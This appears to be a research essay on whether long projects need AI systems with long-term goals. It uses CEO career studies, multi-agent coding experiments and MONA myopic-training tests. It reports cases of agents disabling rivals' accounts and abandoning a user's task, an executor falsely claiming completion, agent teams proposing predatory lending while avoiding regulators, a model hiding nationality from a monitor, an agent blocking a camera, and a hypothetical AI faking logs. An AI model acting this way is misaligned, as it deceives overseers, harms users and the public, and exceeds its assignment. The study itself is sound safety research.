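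Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019), in *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, studied events that unexpectedly shorten a career. Their sample was 60 US chief executives who stayed in office after falling seriously ill or after a close relative fell ill or died. Compared with similar companies, these executives' companies reduced research spending by 0.75 percent of assets, from an average of 6.52 percent. They also cut other investment and paid more to shareholders, and their performance improved. The researchers concluded that the executives had mostly cut wasteful spending.

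Sixty cases is a small sample, and it leaves out 16 executives whom their companies replaced within a year. The result is also hard to reconcile with the Danish study in which profits fell after a chief executive's relative died. An executive with a sick child may start fewer projects because she has less time, whatever she thinks about the distant future. The published version, *Reductions in CEO career horizons and corporate policies* (2021), suggests that performance also improved because managers below the chief executive were probably competing for a job that might soon be vacant, which would have strengthened their own career concerns.

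Researchers who study inventions disagree in a similar way. Cho and Kim (2017), in *Horizon problem and firm innovation*, studied 681 US firms and found fewer breakthroughs under chief executives near the end of their careers. Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu, in *CEO career horizon and innovation*, compared patents on renewable energy with patents on cleaner fossil fuels at 105 oil and gas companies. The companies favored renewable energy most when their chief executives were either far from retirement or close to it. Joo and colleagues think executives about to retire want to leave a legacy. To check that career horizon was the cause, they used statistics such as consumer prices in the year of the executive's birth. Those statistics mostly reflect the executive's age, so they can't separate the effect of being close to retirement from the effect of belonging to an older generation.

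Where researchers find cuts at all, the cuts are usually around a tenth of spending, far smaller than the collapse in effort that the two-year example predicts. This suggests that losing some of one's long-range stake in a company does limited harm. But the test is only partial, because a retiring chief executive still has children, a reputation and perhaps shares, so nobody in these studies came close to having no goals beyond the job. Chief executives are also responsible for the end result, so the studies provide little evidence about contractors who never had that responsibility.

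### A consultant, a postdoc and a salaried engineer

Limited roles may work only because the people in them have long-range goals, but those goals may concern only pay and standing, not the project. To see how far the first is true of a particular worker, we can ask whether the work would suffer if she had no later career, and for the second, whether she would mind if the project ended the day after she left.

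Suppose the tunnel company hires a consultant for six weeks to forecast how many passengers will use the railway. Nobody will know for ten years whether she was right, so her reputation is the main thing that stops her from copying the numbers from another project. If she had no later career to protect, she might well copy them. Chief executives seem to become less careful in a similar situation. University of Arkansas' *CEOs Issue More Optimistic Earnings Forecasts in Terminal Year of Employment* reports that they make more forecasts, and more optimistic ones, in their last year. The consultant's future career gives her a reason to be careful, but she may not care about the railway at all. Her next client will probably ask the tunnel company for a reference, and the company wanted the tunnel approved. A high forecast may so be good for her career and bad for the public, much as Flyvbjerg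 found that low cost estimates help promoters.

A postdoc with a two-year contract should have the strongest career concerns of the three, because employers know the least about his ability. He would probably not work such long hours without the hope of a permanent post, but that hope also distorts his choices, because he needs papers before his contract ends and may avoid a five-year experiment. The investigator therefore has to divide a long program into publishable pieces, as Weiss had to find a detector that his students could use for their theses. But at least some temporary workers want the result for its own sake, and a postdoc may care about the scientific question and take it to his next job. Weiss kept working on the atomic clock after Zacharias lost interest, though that work never led to a paper.

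The salaried engineer has designed ventilation for the same company for fifteen years. Her employer knows how good she is, so one more good year will do little for her reputation. She still does the work properly because inspectors will test the fans and her manager reads her drawings. Of the three, she would probably be least affected by losing her later career, but the company might lose the suggestions nobody asks her for, such as that lower trains would cost less than smaller fans. *The career-horizon problem in capital investments for lone-founder and long-tenure acquirer CEOs* (Silberzahn and Arrègle, 2019) found something comparable among chief executives, who usually avoid large investments as retirement approaches. This was less true of founders and others who strongly identified with their firms.

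A project seems to rely most on its workers' long-range goals when nobody can check their work before they leave. The consultant's forecast is the clearest example, and the fans are the opposite case. If this is right, the objection is strongest for work that is hard to check, which is also where Carlsmith thought rewarding an AI one step at a time would fail.

Even if the workers' goals concern only pay and standing, that would not be reassuring. Carlsmith's schemer resembles the engineer who makes good widgets because she wants a raise. If AI systems needed a motive like hers to work well, they could do their jobs without caring about the project and still have a reason to deceive their trainers.

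### Agency rents

Companies prosper despite employing people whose goals differ from the company's, and some economists take this as a reason not to worry much about AI. An agent who knows more than the person who hired them can usually gain something extra, called an agency rent. For example, a contractor who knows that a tunnel's drainage will take twelve months may say fourteen and collect two months' extra pay. In most economic models these rents are modest. The economist Robin Hanson argued that Paul Christiano's account of how AI could go wrong would require enormous rents, and that principal-agent research gives strong evidence against that.

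Christiano replied that his account needs only ordinary rents. AI systems could collect them for years, become influential as a group, and later use that influence in a conflict with people. The economic models usually end when the job does, so they measure how much the contractor keeps but not what he does with it afterward. A contractor who cared about nothing after the job would have no reason to save his extra pay, so the danger Christiano describes depends on the AI systems having goals that extend beyond the job.

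The models also leave out much of what worries people about advanced AI. Nearly all assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Researchers who wanted to apply the models to AI asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a principal who rewards an AI for reducing carbon dioxide. He replied that if she expects the AI to capture the gas, and doesn't think of a chemical reaction that would also reduce it but kill everyone, she may be rewarding the AI for killing everyone. He thought economists seldom study such cases because the conclusion is obvious. Economists also rarely study principals who reason less well than their agents. The researchers who consulted Garrett searched for such models and found only two. The literature is therefore useful for thinking about AI systems that people can roughly keep up with, but the modest rents it predicts are weak evidence about more capable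 ones.

### Other differences between staff and AI

An AI safety researcher suggested in an online discussion that we think of training an AI as hiring a worker who arrives as ten thousand copies, each thinking fifty times faster than everyone else. In this analogy, the employer runs a nonprofit and hopes to hand it over to the new staff one day. If some of them turn out badly and work in personnel, they will hire more like themselves, and the nonprofit may drift from its purpose.

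Others in the discussion thought the comparison was too hard on AI. Human employees also flatter their bosses, prepare for interviews and claim to have finished work that they haven't. One participant added that a programmer whose manager asks for a new feature will wonder whether it will help her get promoted, while an AI's written reasoning is almost entirely about the feature. The researcher who made the comparison agreed that AI systems trained on short tasks probably have fewer long-term goals than people do. Another participant expected this to change, because an AI doing larger programming jobs will have to consider whether it is leaving a mess for whoever comes next. But thinking about the next programmer is a skill that an AI could use to earn approval today, as Carlsmith's business adviser does by planning for next year.

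There are several other differences between staff and AI systems, and they don't all favor the same side.

A person remembers last year, but an AI model usually starts each session with only what it learned in training and whatever text someone gives it. This makes it harder for an AI to carry out a private plan over months, which supports the view that limited roles will be safe. But lack of memory affects plans more than goals. A man who forgot everything overnight could still wake up each morning wanting to compose music, and a goal in a model's weights would likewise be there in every session. The safety advantage also shrinks as developers give AI systems notes and records to work from.

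The ability to copy AIs mostly strengthens the case for worry. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the tunnel's designer would hide a fault and an independent 5 percent chance that the inspector would let it through. The chance that the fault gets past both is 0.25 percent. If the designer and inspector are copies of one AI, whatever leads one to hide the fault will probably lead the other to let it through, so the chance could be close to 5 percent. The tunnel's five successive directors might lose sight of its purpose, but five copies would all start with the same goals, including any that nobody intended. In the critics' favor, developers who test one copy learn something about all of them, and copies with the same goals may have less reason to quarrel over status.

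At fifty times human speed, an AI could do ten years of thinking in about ten weeks. Some projects that outlast a human career might then fit inside a single training episode, and an AI could finish one without caring about anything after the episode. This supports the critics, though physical processes such as concrete setting or patients recovering would still take time. Speed also makes supervision harder, because a manager who checked the work once a day would see fifty days of it at a time. Greenblatt's short-sighted employee could therefore do much more damage before the manager redirected him.

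An engineer who signs off on an unsafe tunnel may lose her license or be taken to court years after her contract ends, so she has reason to care about the tunnel after she leaves. An AI has no license or savings to lose. This supports the worry that long-term work needs AI systems with lasting goals, because it removes one of the reasons that limited roles work for people. Developers can switch off or retrain an AI much more easily than a company can sue an engineer, but that prospect would deter only an AI that cared about its future. A developer who wants AI systems without long-term goals will therefore have to rely on checking their work instead of on threats.

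An employer has to choose from people whose goals formed long before the interview, then offer them something they want. Training changes the worker directly. The ventilation engineer needs a reason to do good work, but developers can adjust an AI until it does good work without expecting anything later. This is the best answer to the objection that limited roles depend on careers, because careers may only be a way to get good work out of people, in which case AI systems might not need them.

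Training can give an AI goals its developers never intended, such as a lasting desire for gold coins. An employer can guess a good deal about what a new engineer wants from knowing other people, but developers have much less to go on and have to test the AI to find out what it wants. An AI may behave well in those tests, as a job candidate does in an interview, but unlike most candidates, it could be working in ten thousand places the following week.

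## AI agents organized like a company

Developers already run AI agents in teams organized like companies, in which some agents plan, others each carry out a task, and sometimes another inspects the results. An agent has no career, savings or license to protect, so these teams come closer than any human organization to showing what workers can do when they have nothing at stake beyond their assignment. The evidence is imperfect because nobody can determine a model's goals by looking inside it, and because most of the figures come from companies reporting on AI agents they sell.

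### Handing a job to the next session

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a large job fills that window many times. The harness, which is the program that runs the model, can either summarize the conversation so far and let the model continue from the summary, or start a new session with no memory of the earlier work. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares working through such new sessions to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

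The engineers found that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, could not build a good copy of Anthropic's chat website from a one-line request, even when the harness summarized the conversation each time the context window filled up. The agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of space in the middle of a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would see that much of the site already worked and declare the job done. It had only a vague request to compare the existing work with.

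The engineers dealt with both problems by having the agents write files:

1. The first session gets special instructions to prepare the project. It writes a script that starts the software and a progress file in which sessions record what they have done. It also saves a first version of the code in Git, a program that keeps every saved version.
2. The same session turns the one-line request into a list of more than 200 features and marks all of them as failing. One entry covers the "new chat" button and gives the steps for testing it.
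3. Each later session begins by reading the progress file and the history of changes in Git.
4. It chooses one failing feature, builds it and tests it.
5. It saves the code, marks the feature as passing and updates the progress file. The next session starts again at step 3.

A summary of the post, Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes the steps for later sessions. According to a talk summary by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), the list is in JSON, a rigid data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it.

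Relay's players could also read the original problem at every handoff, but most of their chains failed. Anthropic's sessions have more room to work than the players had in their ten-minute turns, and the list divides the goal into pieces that one session can finish and check. A session whose only goal is to change one entry from failing to passing will still move the project forward.

The list works much like the requirements that Simon thought came with a job, and it has the same limit. If people turn out to dislike the website, no entry will change back to failing, and a session that follows its instructions will go on to the next feature. A session can also do the wrong work because of its notes. In one comparison in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a session that resumed an old conversation spent its first hour checking only syntax highlighting, the one open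 item in its notes. Six hours later it still passed the same tests. A session that began with an empty conversation on the same code did clearly better, although in most of the comparisons the two approaches had similar results.

Sometimes the harness has to supply persistence as well as memory. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent was meant to run for tens of hours. After a few hours it became less active and often fell into idle loops, so the harness started a new session every hour, with a five-minute warning to update the memory files. The model also often announced that it was done, and each time the harness replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The timer and the stock reply kept the model going, so it didn't need any desire to work for tens of hours. Greenblatt had this kind of agent in mind when he said that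 people understood why agents kept returning to their tasks.

Files can also preserve a team of agents. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) is a manual for software that stores each agent's role, decisions, messages and tasks on disk. A dropped connection can end the session and shut down every agent, but one command rebuilds the team from these records.

Newer models need less of this help. An engineer at Anthropic wrote in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 started wrapping up early as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window, so the harness had to keep starting fresh sessions. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the engineer dropped the fresh sessions. Opus 4.6 then worked coherently on one program for more than two hours without a harness dividing the work into stages. Some of the persistence therefore now comes from the trained model instead of the harness. This gain in skill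 need not involve a lasting goal, but it makes it harder to identify the code that keeps an agent at its task.

### Cursor's agents without a leader

A chain of sessions does one thing at a time, but a large project needs many agents working at once. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tried several ways of organizing them while building a web browser from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, describes one in which all the agents had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock kept two agents from claiming the same task. The agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three.

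After a simpler method replaced the lock, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin wrote that "no agent took responsibility for hard problems or end-to-end implementation", and work went on for long periods without progress. The agents were all working on the same project, so a common goal was apparently not enough to make any of them take on its hard parts. Another, more ordinary explanation is that large changes to shared code are more likely to collide with other agents' work. Lin's later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, says the agents were avoiding conflict.

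Cursor next gave the agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start subplanners for particular areas. Each worker focused on one task until it was finished and ignored the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Hundreds of workers ran this way for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Willison (2026), an independent developer who commented on the experiment, had predicted days earlier that someone would build a full web browser mostly with AI by 2029. Cursor's browser didn't meet that standard, and Lin later admitted that it fell far short of polished software.

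The change of roles may not explain the difference, because Cursor also changed its models and instructions along the way, and Lin gives no score for the agents with equal status. He thought the wording of the instructions mattered more than the model or the harness.

The later post describes how Cursor tried giving the responsibility to different agents. In one version, a planner worked out the whole approach in advance and an executor carried it out. This was too rigid, because agents that went in a bad direction could not correct themselves until the next cycle, much like the freelancers in fixed workflows. Cursor then let the executor plan as well, but this gave it too many jobs. It slept at random, did the workers' tasks itself and claimed to have finished when it hadn't.

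In the final version, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for and writes no code. When a worker finishes, it writes a handoff that includes its concerns and anything it did differently from the plan, and the harness sends this to the planner that created the task. The planner can then change the plan, so for the length of a run it comes close to having a lasting goal.

Cursor had also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but removed it because it was a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Apollo's control board was a similar checkpoint, but a mistake in a rocket stage is far more expensive to undo than a mistake in code. Lin found that requiring perfect code at every step slowed everything down, while small errors did little harm because another agent would soon fix them.

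Lin and his colleagues set the goal that the root planner worked toward. He says a run needed no intervention once it started, but they rewrote the instructions between runs. Under the early instructions, agents spent their time on features that few websites use and ignored speed. One version of the browser had a design that could never have supported a complete browser, which Lin blamed on his own specification. He observed that agents follow instructions to the end, whether the instructions are good or bad. A tunnel company's planner that behaved like this would handle every flood and strike along the route but never consider whether the route was a mistake.

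### Rebuilding a database

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) reports a cleaner test. Cursor told its old and new systems to build all of SQLite, a widely used database program, from the program's 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the internet or the original code, and they weren't told about the tests that would grade the result. Both systems had the same amount of time for each choice of models. After four hours, the new system passed between 73 and 85 percent of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11 and 77 percent. The new system eventually passed all of them with every choice of models.

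Both systems had planners, so the difference can't come from having someone in charge of the whole. Much of it seems to come from whether agents knew what other agents had decided. Planners in the old system were unaware of each other and built the same component in different ways. In a run with the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced three packages for SQL, a language for querying databases, and more than 70,000 conflicts between changes before Cursor paused the run. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Its planners had to make sure that no question was decided in two parts of the project, agents recorded decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent settled conflicts.

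Wei Dai defended the view that companies waste effort largely because people want different things. The agents in the Grok run were copies of one model with one overall assignment and no promotions to compete for, yet they constantly got in each other's way. This is stronger evidence than Relay provides that scattered knowledge causes trouble by itself.

Cursor also saved money by putting the most capable model in charge. When Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, did the work, the workers cost $411. When GPT-5.5 did both, the workers cost $9,373, and Lin says the quality was similar. At Sony, Morita held the goal while engineers who knew more than he did built the player. Cursor's savings give developers a reason to do the opposite and let the strongest system decide what everyone else does next.

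All of this work was short compared with building a tunnel. Lin's longest example, in which agents rewrote part of Cursor's own product, took a little over three weeks, and he said it still needed careful review. Because the agents work quickly, these results are relevant to large jobs, but they don't show how agents would pursue a goal over years of changing circumstances.

### Comparisons with a single agent

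Lin's accounts don't show whether a team was better than one good agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In another, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. In the other two, the agents could talk to each other, one with an orchestrator and one without. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

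On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator raised the average score by about 81 percent, from 0.349 to 0.631, because agents could investigate different sources at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than the single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. A team used one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third did anything useful. On software repairs, teams did 2 to 15 percent worse, but the researchers tested each combination on only 20 repairs.

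Mistakes spread less when an orchestrator checked the work. Kim and colleagues put error amplification at 17.2 for a team of separate agents and 4.4 for a team with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra computing that poor coordination caused, not the number of wrong answers. The researchers put amplification in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. If a single agent failed 40 of 100 tasks, a team would fail 44 to 52.

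The tasks were short and no agent had to hand one over to a successor, so the study measures the drawbacks of dividing work but provides little evidence on whether someone must keep wanting the result. The researchers also found that a team usually stopped helping once one agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks alone. Models have improved a lot since then, so one agent may now be best for a wider range of work.

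Part of the benefit of a team may come from giving each agent an empty context window. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* found that clearing a single agent's conversation gave about the same improvement as adding subagents, when both cost the same. Lin similarly thinks Cursor's system scales mainly because a planner's window never fills up with details and a worker's never fills up with plans.

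*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text each agent had to process while a team built an application. The amount fell until the team reached around eight agents, then rose as coordination began to dominate. This result fits Wentworth's suspicion that organizations work worse as they grow, though it concerns the amount of text processed rather than the quality of the work, and Cursor has found uses for hundreds of agents.

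Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a longer test of leadership, in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a fantasy game that people could play on the web. Some swarms were told only to form teams, others had prescribed roles, and others had a chief executive agent that assigned the work. The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with interfaces that players couldn't understand and a speed that didn't suit people.

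This counts against generalizing from Cursor's experience that putting one agent in charge rescues a project. The tasks differed in an important way, though, because browsers have published standards and SQLite has a manual, while nobody had written down what would make the fantasy game fun. The researchers concluded that models have poor taste in games and currently need a lot of human direction.

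Agents worked well without a leader when their tasks didn't depend on each other. In the same research, 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They built their own tools and began to specialize, and a swarm running the model Mythos Preview found 266 flaws at a fairly steady rate. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Missing a flaw in one file didn't affect the other agents' searches, so no agent had to keep the whole project in mind.

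### When no agent looks after the whole

Dividing the work can also cause a team to lose a goal that each agent would have respected alone. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), published on Anthropic's research blog, Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared teams with single agents on twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten were consulting jobs based on real cases in which US agencies took action against companies, and two were software projects.

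In one consulting job, a bank asked how to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent running Opus 4.1 recognized that the most profitable plan was predatory lending and proposed programs to improve customers' finances instead. It scored 0.1 out of 1 on the business goal and 1.0 on ethics. A team of agents running the same model proposed seeking customers in low-income areas for loans that refinanced automatically, and included a plan to attract less attention from regulators. The team scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

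Teams did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics in all twelve tasks. In the software projects, such as a news recommender meant to attract views without spreading misinformation, each agent solved its own part and none kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. In the consulting jobs, some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations.

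Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which the two goals conflicted. The result depended heavily on the model. The gap in the consulting jobs was much smaller with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested for safety as an agent. Models from other developers started with lower ethics scores but also showed a smaller gap. Whether the team was flat or hierarchical made little difference.

The client's request stated the business goal, so that goal shaped the agents' assignments. The concern for borrowers came from the model's training, and an agent can act on it only if it sees enough of the plan to notice that borrowers are at risk. An agent calculating the revenue from an eighteen-month loan may not see that much. Similarly, an AI that secretly had an unwanted goal years away might find it hard to serve that goal from inside one small task, because it wouldn't know what the task was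 for. Shen and colleagues didn't test this, and a planner that saw the whole project wouldn't have this difficulty.

### In a file, in instructions or in the model

A goal kept in a file lasts as long as the file does, even if its author leaves, and anyone can read or change it. In Anthropic's newer harness, a planner turned a single sentence about a video game maker into a specification with 16 features, then stopped. Another agent built the program, and an evaluator clicked through it and reported whatever didn't match what the builder and evaluator had agreed on. When the engineer removed the planner, the builder worked without a specification and made a less complete program. The planner was needed only until it had written the goal down. This worked for a job of several hours, when little could happen to make the specification outdated.

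A planner can apply the goal in its instructions to new events, because it interprets the instructions each time something changes. But the goal normally lasts only for the run. Afterward, the same model will plan a database if someone asks for one, just as Christiano's adviser would help a user get Y after helping them get X.

An agent without lasting goals can still follow an instruction in ways that resemble what people fear from agents that have them. In another experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents at first assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code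 as a rival's. Their goals were only hours old and came entirely from a prompt. Similarly, in July 2026 many separate OpenAI agents joined an attack that nobody had assigned to them.

The later models tended to settle their differences, and 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of these runs, the agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up their user's task. So at least some agents will give up an assigned goal for reasons that seemed good to them, though the user might have wanted them to ask first.

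A goal in the trained model would carry over between sessions, as some habits already do. Cursor's agents tended to avoid changing the central parts of a program even when those parts needed changing. Lin thinks they learned this caution from working on existing code alongside people. Cursor had to give them explicit permission to break things.

People set the goal for each project, and files and planners kept it available during the run. None of these developers trained a model to want the particular browser, database or game. But training does give models a general tendency to finish whatever their instructions describe, and these experiments can't show whether that tendency is a lasting goal or only produces a new short-term goal in each session.

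Developers could learn more by changing the goal partway through a long run. They would replace the planner's instructions and every file that mentioned the old goal, then start new sessions with the half-finished code still in place. If the agents' goal had been in the files, they should switch to the new project at once. If they kept trying to finish the old one, the developers would first need to check whether the agents had inferred the old goal from the code, since a half-built browser makes its intended purpose fairly obvious.

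## Whether AI can be trained to do long work without long-term goals

Suppose organizations can do long work with people who never look beyond their own tasks, as long as someone else keeps redirecting them. To copy this arrangement, AI developers would need to know how to make AI systems that also look no further than their own tasks. They would probably copy it only if such systems were about as useful as ones that pursue distant results themselves.

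### Judging a step before anyone sees the result

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues for training an AI on people's judgment of its steps. Carlsmith later compared this approach with training on long episodes. If the AI advised a company on hiring and product launches, people would judge each decision before its outcome was known, and training would reward decisions that looked good at that point. Engineers were similarly confident in the James Webb Space Telescope before it was deployed, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

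Ought had two reasons for preferring to supervise the process rather than the results. In work such as forecasting decades ahead, the results arrive too late to train on, so judging the reasoning may be the only option. If training rewards an AI for measured results, a capable enough AI may also find it easier to corrupt the measurements than to do the work.

Ought wanted to divide the work into small steps that people could follow, as in Relay. The researcher Holden Karnofsky favored a version without this requirement. The AI may think for hours in a way that nobody understands, as long as it can't affect the outside world while it thinks. It then proposes a step, and someone judges the proposal before anyone carries it out.

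### Two ways to reward a step

Suppose an AI takes T steps, numbered 1 to T, and gets a reward r(i) for step i. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes it to choose, at step i, the action with the highest expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T)

The discount γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81 percent of its full value.

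*Myopic training* rewards each step on its own and never for what the step later leads to, which is the same as setting γ to 0. An AI trained only this way might never prepare for anything. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore added an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later, A(i), so that the AI maximizes

r(i) + A(i)

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer looks ahead, but the training doesn't pass any later reward back to the step.

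For example, an AI might design the tunnel's ventilation by first writing the test that the fans must pass and then designing the fans. Suppose the overseer checks only that the test is correct, so an easy test and a demanding one each earn 1 point. The fan design then earns 1 point if the test is easy and 0.5 if it is demanding. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, ordinary reinforcement learning values the easy test at 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and the demanding test at 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, so the AI learns to write easy tests. Under myopic training each test is worth 1, so training doesn't favor the easy one. If the overseer adds 0.2 points for demanding tests because they expose weak fans, the demanding test is worth 1.2 and the easy one 1, so the AI learns to write demanding tests.

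If this works as intended, the episode in Carlsmith's strict sense is a single step, even if the project lasts ten years, but the AI still has a reason to make that step look better than it is.

### What happened in three tests

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. They were especially concerned with multi-step hacks, since each step may look harmless. In their main comparisons, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

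In one test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer rewarded correct test cases but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them but failed a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model received less training reward, but its code did better on the separate tests.

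In another test, the same kind of model summarized a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced nearly perfect decisions, which should have been impossible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize.

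The model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. It praised the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. With MONA, the model scored about 70 percent, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the nationality in its tone. The researchers suspect that it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether monitoring teaches AI systems to hide things, but it does show that passing rewards back can teach two steps to cooperate in a way nobody intended.

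The third test was a simple simulation in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole, monitored by a camera. The run should end after one box, but an agent that blocks the camera can collect a reward for two. Agents that planned many steps ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, agents had to plan somewhat further ahead to do the job well, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which they did it without cheating.

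MONA stopped working when the approval depended on results. In the loan test, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each application, then based approval of the summary on how well the copy's decision turned out. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to those signals. An overseer can base approval on forecasts, prediction markets or the AI's own explanation, but not on actual results.

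These experiments tested whether MONA removes a bad incentive, and two of them had only two steps, so they don't show that MONA can train an AI to do multi-year work. Carlsmith's four reasons for pessimism about his billion-dollar adviser apply here too. They concern checking the AI's work, controlling what it wants, keeping people from converting it into a long-term agent, and competing with companies that don't use it.

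### Whether people can check the work

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the difficulty of checking could make the approach useless for powerful AI. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he accepts that judging steps in advance would avoid rewarding an AI for grabbing power in the real world. But he thinks the loss of capability could be "potentially infinite", because the AI might be unable to do anything significant.

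Byrnes imagines a worker who believes, each time she writes an email, that the world will end just before she presses Send. She also believes that her boss will then judge whether sending the email seems like a good idea, and that nothing else will ever matter to her. When the world doesn't end, she believes the same about her next email. Even the most short-sighted real employee knows that people may reply to an email and that there will be a meeting next week. This is a stronger version of the objection that contractors have careers to protect.

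He expects such a worker to do badly for several reasons:

- *Context.* An AI designing an airplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. To reward this properly, the overseer has to recognize it as more useful than a thousand or a million similar questions. That could require nearly as much knowledge of the project as the AI has.
- *Finding things out.* An AI might ask to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of the rules. It may already know them and have learned that such requests look responsible. Training can reward requests that seem likely to resolve its uncertainty, but not specifically those that do.
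- *Good ideas that nobody understands.* In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move in the game of Go, known as move 37, that experts at first took for a mistake. A human overseer would probably have marked it down.

Farquhar and colleagues accept the point about move 37 and regard the loss as necessary for safety. On context, MONA allows the AI to explain each step, and the overseer can spend a lot of time on a judgment during training. The overseer also doesn't have to be right every time. In the discussion of a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, Shah gave the example of an AI booking a restaurant table. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on the menu, the next step is to go back, and the overseer can see what has happened so far. He expected an AI like this to be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

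A mistake in a restaurant booking does little harm and is easy to see, while a tunnel designer's mistake could stay hidden for years. But Byrnes says that his objection may not apply to language models. He has in mind an AI that learns mostly by trial and error, as he thinks people do. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing what engineers ask their suppliers, so it may propose the useful question even if the reward for it is barely higher than for other questions. On a long project, the overseer's main problem may be that catching up takes too much time, as it did for Relay's players.

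Current models have trouble with work that is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* observes that they seem to barely try on such tasks, especially conceptual work and writing. *Alignment is not solved* reports little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, even though researchers spent much of 2025 studying how to supervise them.

Rewarding results wouldn't solve this problem, though. Nobody can train an AI on the outcomes of hundreds of ten-year tunnel projects, and someone still has to decide what counts as a good essay. When people can't check the work and its results arrive late, both kinds of training lack a reliable signal. Ought argued that people can sometimes recognize good reasoning even then.

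### Whether developers can control what the AI wants

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that training on short tasks should by default produce an AI that aims only at short-term results. They imagine an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward, and then collect high rewards on later tasks. They think it won't do this if training rewards each task separately.

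They say that GPT-3, an early language model, behaved as they would expect. Training rewarded it for predicting the next word. If it had been trying to raise its total score over a long text, it could have written "blah" over and over, because each "blah" is easy to predict after the first few, but it did not.

Farquhar and colleagues' programming test supports Barak and Edelman's view, but it also shows how easily developers could lose this protection. Once training passed rewards back by just one step, the model learned to write tests that made its next task easy.

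Paul Christiano replied to Barak and Edelman in 2022 with a way that developers might extend an AI's horizon by accident while fixing a problem. His example is an AI that writes software for a business:

1. The developer finds that judging code on paper works less well than running it, so training rewards whatever looks good in the first hour after release.
2. The AI learns to write code that hides errors, alters logs or fakes user reports, because this also makes the first hour look good.
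3. Weeks later, the developer discovers some of the tampering, perhaps by talking to users directly.
4. The developer labels these cases as bad behavior and adds them to the training.
5. The AI may learn not to tamper. Or it may learn not to tamper in any way that the developer would discover later, which requires it to care about what happens weeks after its task.
6. The developer keeps finding problems later and training against them, which favors an AI that looks further and further ahead.

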